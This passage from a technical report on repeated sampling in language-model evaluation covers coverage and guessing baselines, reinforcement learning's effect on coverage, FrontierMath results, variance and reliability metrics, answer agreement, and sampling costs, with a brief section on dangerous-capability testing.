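Guessing works even better when the guesses are answers that question writers tend to use. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keep Guessing?* on the 128 MATH problems for which Brown and colleagues had published thousands of attempts. Their baseline ignores the question and guesses the k most common answers in MATH's training set for every problem. With 1,000 guesses per problem, the guesses include the correct answer for 73% of the problems.

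Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, so it solved about 89% of the questions the list missed. But ten attempts by the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91% with far fewer tokens. All the Pythia models, including the one whose coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%, did worse than the list. On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list beat the models tested once the number of attempts was large enough. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, since the list never repeats a guess and a model often does, but it is still a useful check on whether a rise in coverage has anything to do with the questions.

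Yona and colleagues also read ten of Pythia-12B's attempts that reached the correct answer. Pythia-12B was the best of the models that scored below the list. The reasoning was wrong in nine of the ten. In one of those nine, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happened to be the right number of miles.

Brown and colleagues had found much less of this problem when they checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. So when a fairly capable model correctly answers a problem within its range, its reasoning is usually valid. Valid reasoning is less common on problems the model rarely solves, which matter most at large n. In the manual check from Brown's Oxford thesis, described earlier, only 21 of 63 correct answers to such MATH problems had correct reasoning. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a random guess has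 almost no chance of passing the checker.

### Counting only what the model solves often enough

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from OMEGA, a set of generated mathematics problems. The test questions in one of its probability tasks have only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage on this task with 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would have done the same.

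Their alternative is to count a question only if the model gets it right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If pᵢ is the model's success rate on question i, then

Cover@τ = the share of questions with pᵢ ≥ τ.

The three invented questions have success rates of 70%, 30% and 10%. Cover@τ is therefore 66.7% at τ = 20%, 33.3% at τ = 50% and 0% at τ = 80%. Coverage at a large n would be close to 100%.

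Ordinary coverage turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so integrating from 0 to p and averaging over the questions gives

coverage at k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the result is single-attempt accuracy. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%, and at k = 8,192, nearly all of it is on thresholds below 0.1%. Coverage at large k therefore measures how many questions the model solves at least a tiny fraction of the time, and guesses are hardest to tell from solutions at such low success rates.

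The threshold can change which model looks better. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OMEGA with several kinds of reinforcement learning, then tested it on problems unlike those in training. GRPO is a standard method, and KL-Cov is a variant meant to preserve variety in the attempts. These are averages over five tasks:

| | Single-attempt accuracy | Cover@20% | Cover@80% |
|---|---|---|---|
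| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the probability task, the untrained model had clearly higher coverage than the trained ones at large k. It kept that lead only at very low thresholds, and its score had dropped sharply by the time τ reached 2.5%.

The right threshold depends on the task. It has to be above the rate of lucky guesses, so 20% would be too low for four-option questions, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. But a high threshold excludes real solutions that are rare. A valid Lean proof still counts if the model finds it only once in 1,000 attempts, and any threshold above 0.1% would exclude it.

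### Whether training can go beyond coverage

If the correct attempts are real solutions, training might make the model produce them more often, even though selectors often fail to find them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning works roughly this way. The model generates a group of attempts at each practice question, and a program checks the final answers. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

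Training that compares attempts within a group only works if the attempts differ in quality. When every attempt in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, only about one group of eight in 125 would contain a correct answer. A model's coverage before training may therefore limit its accuracy afterwards.

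Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often improved single-attempt accuracy but did not raise coverage at large k, and sometimes lowered it. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. If they are right, best-of-n on the untrained model is a ceiling for this kind of training when n is large.

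In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning corrected 29 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's wrong greedy answers on GSM8K. The untrained model solved all 29 questions within 64 attempts, but this is weaker support than it sounds because its average success rate on them was already 23.5% per attempt. Most were ordinary questions that greedy decoding happened to get wrong, so they reveal little about questions near the limit of the model's ability. The paper also reports that another 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and concludes that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

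Even on the sceptical view, the limit applies only to training that relies on the model's own attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that training on solutions from a stronger model raises coverage. It also cites a proof that no reinforcement learning method of this family can make progress if the model never generates a correct answer. With plain sampling, though, almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is how rare a correct answer can be before training misses it.

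Practice on easier questions may raise a model's success rate on a hard question from almost nothing to a level where some groups of attempts contain a correct one, and ordinary training can then raise it further. In that case, coverage measured before training would be a poor guide to final accuracy. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to write practice questions and another to solve them, with the difficulty increasing as the solver improves. This improved accuracy by more than 20% in relative terms on several hard benchmarks, but higher accuracy alone cannot show whether the model learned to solve new questions or became more reliable on ones it could already sometimes solve.

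### Evidence from agents that search

Most of the evidence for a ceiling comes from mathematics, where a model works alone. A search agent may have more to learn, since it can use the result of one search to decide on the next. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a search agent did as well in one attempt as the original model, GLM 4.5 Air, did in the best of eight. Its best of two beat the original's best of 16. The paper concludes that the agent learned to solve problems the original could not.

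KARL's averages do not establish that training let the model solve problems it previously had no chance of solving. Suppose every problem is equally hard and training raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 35%. Before training, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 34% of the time, against 35% for a single attempt after training. At least one of 16 attempts succeeds 56% of the time before training, against 58% for two attempts after it. This example reproduces both of KARL's comparisons, even though the original model had some chance of solving every problem.

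Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared individual problems instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that require searching a small set of documents, then tested it on three sets of 100 problems. The first set was mathematics without a search tool, which served as a control. Comparison questions need two separate facts. Bridge questions need two facts in sequence, such as the director of a film and then that person's nationality. The table gives the number of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts:

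| | Before training | After training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, while coverage rose. If training only made existing answers more likely, the gain should be largest with one attempt and shrink as k grows, but the opposite happened. Training the same model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions reduced its bridge coverage to 73. It also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the imitating model used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 before training and 46 after reinforcement learning.

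These counts are small, however, and questions with a low success rate will move in and out of the solved group by chance, as the three gains and three losses in mathematics show. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would have a 22% chance of splitting at least as unevenly as five to one. Pooling the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would have about a 4% chance. This is moderate evidence of a real effect, but only for one model with seven billion parameters.

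Zhai and colleagues say that training expands what the agent can do, but they explain the result as a shift of probability towards strategies the model already had. Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from 0.1% to 10%. With 64 attempts, the untrained model would miss it 94% of the time and the trained model would almost always solve it, so training would probably seem to have added a new ability. With 10,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve it, and training would seem only to have made an existing answer more likely. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rare a correct answer can be and still count as something the model can do. The rest is still open, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question as debated.

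### The same model with reasoning switched on

Measured coverage can miss some answers that a model can give without further training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model's weights, and so its stored knowledge, were the same in both modes. Most questions asked for a single fact and so needed little step-by-step reasoning. For one of the two question sets, the researchers picked topics with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

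Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both question sets, at up to 100 attempts. The improvement was often larger with many attempts than with one. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled coverage at some numbers of attempts. Coverage measured with reasoning off would therefore have been far too low to use as a ceiling on what the model knew.

Part of the gain from reasoning came from processing more tokens before answering. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, up from 20.6% with reasoning off. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the list into the prompt. With reasoning still off, the model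 recovered most of the gain in coverage.

Coverage depends on the model, its settings, its prompt and its tools, so drawing more attempts in one set-up cannot show what the model would do in another.

### FrontierMath in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath are a good test of the ceiling argument. Guessing is unlikely to matter, since the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Enough time has also passed to compare the estimates with later results. Besides the ChatGPT Agent runs described earlier, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark 32 times in October 2025:

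| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

The gains were shrinking so fast that Epoch AI expected GPT-5's coverage to level off below 50%. As a check, it picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more tries, but not problems that it would solve only very rarely. After 132 failures, the success rate on a single problem could still be as high as 2%. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach.

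The set-up also affected the results. GPT-5 scored 25% in a single run with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with a limit ten times as high. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it was the only one with web search. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

Pooling every run of every model gave 57%. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited runs of all these models would reach at most about 70%, and that the models could not solve roughly 20% of the problems even after allowing for errors in the benchmark. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

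New models account for only part of that difference, because the benchmark had also changed. In 2025, Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems. A review announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The models of 2025 had failed to solve 125 of the 290 private problems in those tiers. There were enough faulty problems to account for nearly all of those failures, although the two groups are unlikely to match so closely. Extra attempts cannot earn credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so part of the estimated ceiling was probably due to errors in the benchmark.

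Tier 4, the hardest tier, allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in one run and eight over two. GPT-5.4 later solved 38%, or about 18, at least once in ten runs. The update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. Even if GPT-5.4 had kept all 18 successes and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have covered 30 of the 41, or 73%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026. Corrections alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, and GPT-5.4's best-of-10 score was not a ceiling for a model released later the same year.

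Epoch AI presented 70% as a limit only for the models of 2025. It also used pooled coverage to estimate roughly where single-run accuracy was heading, arguing that if a current model solves a problem even once, future models will probably solve it reliably. Its projection that accuracy would reach 70% in the first half of 2026 was, if anything, too low. For forecasting, coverage worked better as an estimate of what later models would achieve than as a limit on what they could achieve.

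Announced solutions to open problems are harder to interpret, because readers often do not know n. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark gives each model $300 for each of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. These figures can be compared across models, but they bound only what the models can do with $300 per problem.

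### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In safety testing, coverage can be the most relevant score, because an attacker who wants to break into a computer network may be able to try many times and needs to succeed only once. The attacker can also see whether a break-in worked, so selection is easier and needs no answer key. An average score is better suited to a user who needs the right answer the first time.

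The UK AI Security Institute reports repeated attempts at its simulated cyberattacks, including The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from scouting a network to taking it over completely. The institute plots how many steps a model completes as it uses up to 100 million tokens, and shows the best attempts as separate lines. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts. The unbiased estimator converts that result to a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The average of 30% would badly understate the danger from an attacker who could try five times, though it might be about right for one whose first failure would alert the defenders.

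Developers also change the set-up to bring out as much ability as they can. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards to see how far its hacking abilities went. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI classes the model as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

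Removing safeguards and counting the best attempt both make an estimate more cautious, but neither makes it an upper bound, because a capable attacker might use better tools, a larger budget or further training. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a run of failures shows only that it did not succeed in that set-up with that many attempts. The confidence bound is wide when there are few attempts, so a model that fails all ten attempts at a simulation could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

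## What repeated answers show about variance and reliability

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they answer. Dragoi and colleagues give an extreme example. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each question. Model B always solves half the questions and never solves the others. As with Singh and Singh's two benchmarks, one attempt per question can't tell them apart, but five can:

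| | Average | Best-of-5 | Worst-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knows which questions model B gets right can rely on it for those. Model A has only an even chance of answering any given question correctly, but a user who can check its answers will soon get a correct one by asking again.

### Variation between attempts and between questions

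Score each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, the variance of its score on that question is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 50%, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The value of p also varies from question to question, and its variance across the benchmark measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. If μ is the single-attempt accuracy, the law of total variance gives

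μ(1 − μ) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two right-hand terms prediction variance and data variance. Model A has only prediction variance, and model B has only data variance. For the three invented questions, the total variance is 0.232, of which 0.170 comes from variation between attempts and 0.062 from variation in difficulty.

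Two attempts per question are enough to estimate the split. The chance that at least one is right is p + p(1 − p), and the chance that both are right is p − p(1 − p). Across a benchmark, the expected best-of-2 score is therefore above the average by the prediction variance, and the expected worst-of-2 score is below it by the same amount. On the invented questions, best-of-2 is 53.7% and worst-of-2 is 19.7%, each 17 points from the average of 36.7%.

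The uncertainty in the benchmark score is how far the measured average would typically move if someone repeated the evaluation. It depends on both variances and on the number of questions and attempts.

### The all-n-correct rate

The worst-of-5 score in the worked example was 33.3%, because all five attempts at question 1 happened to be right. The expected value is much lower. If attempts are independent, all n are right with probability p^n, and the mean of this over the questions is the all-n-correct rate. For the three invented questions:

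| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 36.7% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| All-n-correct rate | 36.7% | 19.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the 5.7% comes from question 1, which the model gets right five times in a row 16.8% of the time.

As n grows, the all-n-correct rate falls towards the share of questions with p = 1. With plain sampling that share is zero, because the model always has some chance of answering wrongly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes the rate as a pessimistic bound on a model's abilities, but like coverage, it is hard to interpret unless n is reported. A sensible choice of n is the number of times in a row that someone needs the model to be right. For a 95% chance of getting 20 similar tasks right in a row, p must be about 99.7% or higher.

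Estimating the rate from a pool of attempts works as it does for coverage. If c of N attempts are correct, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the unbiased estimator

C(c, k) / C(N, k),

which is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The obvious shortcut, (c/N)^k, is too high on average. With p = 80%, the true rate for five attempts is 32.8%, but the shortcut averages 40.6% over pools of ten attempts and 36.8% over pools of 20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, gives both formulas, and a reader comparing published figures needs to know which one produced them.

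A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of reliability. After five successes in five attempts, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success probability is only 55%. The usual standard error formula gives zero in this case, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the true probability is exactly one.

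### How far scores fall when every attempt must be right

Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft found that worst-of-5 scores were 10 to 20 points below the average across models and tasks. The drop would be much larger if every question were equally hard. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would have a worst-of-5 score of 17%, a drop of 53 points. The models in the study must therefore have solved many questions almost every time and others almost never, which puts them closer to model B than to model A.

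The drop can be larger for agents. In 2024, *τ-bench* reported that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its simulated customer-service tasks and succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they did in all three.

A small gap between these two scores is a good sign only if both are high. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, so both scores were zero and there was no gap between them.

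Models can be inconsistent even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark of 544 such prompts, arranged in families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

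The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and produced at least one correct answer in every family. But they were consistently right, across repeated runs and the related versions, on an average of only 85.8% of families, with a low of 80.5% and a high of 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

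For the best models, their small error rate mostly explains this gap. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time, and eight in a row 78.4%. Someone automating a task with several such steps still needs to know how often all the answers are right.

The benchmark also overrepresents questions that models get wrong, because each family grew from a prompt that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. A model can fail the requirement to answer all four versions correctly because its answers vary between runs or because some versions are harder, and the score doesn't separate these causes. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

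### Error bars on a benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually meant to measure a skill, such as solving competition problems, rather than performance on one particular list of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. A different sample would have given a different score, even if the model answered every question the same way each time. With M questions and n attempts at each, the standard error of the average is

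√[(variance of p + mean of p(1 − p) / n) / M].

Adding questions reduces both the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between questions and the variance that comes from randomness between attempts, but adding attempts per question reduces only the second. If the questions' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the variance of p is 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6. Miller calculates that in this case two attempts per question instead of one cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds.

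Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between attempts, even though it uses fewer tokens than repeated sampling. For example, if true-or-false questions have the same even spread of success rates, a model at temperature 0 always gives its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes either 0 or 100%. The variation between attempts disappears, but the variance of the success rate p across questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further attempts can't reduce it. Wang measured a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. In comparisons between models, most of the noise came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the attempts at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

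The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this dependence tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Small benchmarks need a different method from the usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that this interval works with thousands of questions but usually greatly understates the uncertainty on small, specialised benchmarks. A model that answers all 30 AIME problems correctly in one run has an estimated standard error of zero, but its true accuracy on such problems could be as low as 90%.

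### The correlation ceiling

Bay and Yearick turn this limit on extra attempts into a striking claim, which is that ten thousand attempts at each question can be worth about two. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences in difficulty:

ρ = variance of p / [μ(1 − μ)].

ρ is also the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly drawn question. If one attempt succeeds, the question is probably easy, so another attempt will probably succeed too. Model A has a ρ of 0 and model B has a ρ of 1. Bay and Yearick found a near-zero correlation between attempts in their repeated sessions, but they measured a different quantity, the correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty.

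Substituting ρ into the standard error gives √[μ(1 − μ) / (M × n_eff)], where

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The effective number of samples, n_eff, is defined so that an average over n attempts at each of M questions is as precise as one attempt at each of M × n_eff different questions. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, the correlation ceiling, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same question. In the data that Brown and colleagues released for two Llama 3 models, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH, so the ceiling was between 1.6 and 2.5.

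Whether the claim holds depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If only these particular questions matter, their difficulty is fixed, so the variance of p adds no uncertainty. The standard error is then √[mean of p(1 − p) / (nM)], which falls towards zero as M grows.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 on MATH. With the same values on a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard errors in percentage points are:

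| Attempts per question | Effective number | Standard error, questions as a sample | Standard error, questions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.83 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 2.05 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.08 | 2.2 | 0.02 |

The fixed column is the right one for questions such as whether another laboratory would get the same score on the same benchmark. Wang gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems, where the goal is to succeed on those exact questions. The other column is right for most benchmarks, and it supports Bay and Yearick's advice to use a limited budget on more questions. Sixty-four attempts at each of 198 questions make 12,672 attempts. Using each attempt on a different question would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.4, if that many good questions were available.

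An evaluator who treats all 12,672 attempts at the 198 questions as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. That is far too small if the questions are a sample and slightly too large if they are fixed. Miller warns against pooling answers this way.

The ceiling limits only how precisely repeated attempts can estimate an average score. Coverage can still rise, because an extra attempt can produce the first correct answer to a question.

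### Comparing two models on the same questions

Extra attempts help much more when the evaluator is comparing two models. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation in difficulty. It does not cancel the variation between attempts, because the two models' attempts are independent.

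Suppose two models both have the average and correlation used in the table, and their success rates across the 198 questions have a correlation of 0.9. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.4 points. With 64 attempts per question it falls to 1.1 points, the same reduction as using about ten times as many questions. For a single model's score, the 64 attempts are equivalent to only about twice as many questions. If each model had answered a separate sample of questions, the standard error of the difference after 64 attempts would still be 3.1 points.

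Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from attempts was typically larger than the noise from questions. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two models need a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance if the evaluator uses one attempt per problem and doesn't pair the scores by problem. Pairing the scores and averaging many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The benefit was larger for two versions of one model that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from attempts, so averaging 36 attempts per problem would let an evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large as a single attempt would.

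A ceiling of two effective attempts is therefore correct for one model's score on a wider population of questions, but evaluators should not use it to choose the number of attempts for a comparison. They can estimate both parts of the noise from a small pilot run. Wang recommends basing the estimate on results for individual questions rather than on the spread of a few overall scores. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

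### Whether agreement means the answer is right

Repeated attempts at a question can agree on a wrong answer. On the three invented questions, five attempts all give the same answer about 8% of the time, and that answer is correct in 69% of those cases, compared with 36.7% for a single attempt. Nearly all of the unanimous wrong answers come from question 3, where the model gives one particular wrong answer in 60% of attempts.

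Agreement is more informative when wrong answers differ from each other. In September 2026, Althoubi measured how often they coincide by counting pairs. If m attempts at a question are wrong, and m_a of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

Σ m_a(m_a − 1) / [m(m − 1)], summed over the wrong answers.

In the worked example, the wrong attempts at question 3 were B, B, B and D. Three of the six possible pairs match, so the index is 50%.

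In Althoubi's Qwen3 experiment, the weights were the same with reasoning off and on, so differences in size or training can't explain a change in this index. The table gives the average collision index for questions with at least two wrong attempts, first with reasoning off and then with it on:

| | Qwen3-8B: off, on | Qwen3-32B: off, on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9%, 50.9% | 29.7%, 48.7% |
| AIME | 14.1%, 26.3% | 9.6%, 19.3% |
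| AMC | 21.8%, 25.3% | 16.3%, 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0%, 77.1% | 60.9%, 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1%, 74.8% | 59.0%, 77.1% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. On GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice, the model used all four options in both modes, but its mistakes concentrated more heavily on one option with reasoning on, so a smaller range of answers isn't the only cause.

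The two modes failed on different sets of questions, which could have distorted the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong attempts on 117 questions with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be questions with one especially tempting mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions where both modes had at least two wrong attempts. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 12.4 points. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such questions, so its jump to 59.4% is weak evidence. Many of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence is the consistent pattern across benchmarks, though it comes from only two models of the same family.

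A higher collision index makes agreement a weaker sign of correctness on a question of given difficulty. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, two attempts are both right 16% of the time and both wrong 36% of the time. If 37.9% of wrong pairs match, as in the lower of the 8B model's two indices on MATH-500, a shared answer is correct 54% of the time. At the higher index, 50.9%, it is correct 47% of the time. But reasoning also makes the model right more often. If it raised the chance of a correct attempt from 40% to 70%, a shared answer would be correct 91% of the time even with the higher index.

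Althoubi also used AUROC to measure how well agreement separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
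| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Agreement was a good signal in both modes. It was slightly better with reasoning off overall, but on only three of the five individual benchmarks. Althoubi suggests that repeated errors explain why Bahuguna could not use agreement to decide when to vote on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning mode can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's two models had one.

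Guessing limits the signal on multiple-choice tests. Gemma-3-12B's AUROC on GPQA Diamond was only 0.605, where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 38.6%, the same as a model would get if it knew 18.1% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options. In that case, 47% of its correct answers would be known and 53% lucky. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above the wrong ones but could only rank lucky answers against wrong ones at chance, so the highest possible AUROC would be 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735.

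Agreement between repeated attempts can rank answers well and still fail as a threshold for trusting them. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its attempts agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the model versions. But the result shows why anyone who accepts answers above some level of agreement should first check that level on questions with known answers, using the same model and kind of question.

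Errors that repeat on every attempt are the hardest to catch. Tan and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Althoubi also describes, drew 15 attempts per question and separated the cases where all 15 gave the same wrong answer. A detector based on how much the answers differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors, but 0.46 on these. The low score is almost inevitable, because the detector relies on disagreement and these answers had none. Such errors did not become rarer in larger models.

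Changing a question slightly can expose some repeated errors that further attempts would miss. When Ding shuffled the options in a multiple-choice test, majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the original agreement came from a preference for a position in the list, and asking the identical question again would have reproduced that preference.

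## What repeated sampling costs in tokens and money

Scoring a benchmark with 64 attempts per question takes about 64 times as many output tokens as scoring it once. The bill for one question is

n × [input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) × output price] + cost of choosing an answer.

The input is the question and any instructions or documents sent with it. The output is the answer the user sees and the reasoning before it, which many providers hide or only summarise. Providers charge for both at the output price. For example, *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor eesel, lists the output price as "including thinking".

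### Scoring 198 questions 64 times

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so sampling 64 answers to each takes 12,672 attempts. The cost depends mostly on how long the model reasons. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost per attempt on these questions of $0.25 for OpenAI's o1 and $0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. At the prices of the time, that is about 4,000 output tokens per attempt for o1 and 5,000 to 6,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

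Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If one attempt uses 300 input tokens, 4,500 reasoning tokens and 500 visible tokens, it costs $0.0024 for the input, $0.18 for the reasoning and $0.02 for the visible answer, or about $0.20 in total. Reasoning accounts for nearly 90% of that cost.

The table gives the cost of the whole benchmark under the same assumption, at prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI:

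| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | One attempt per question | 64 attempts | 64 attempts with batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $50 | $3,206 | $1,603 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | $40 | $2,565 | $1,282 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $20 | $20 | $1,282 | $641 |
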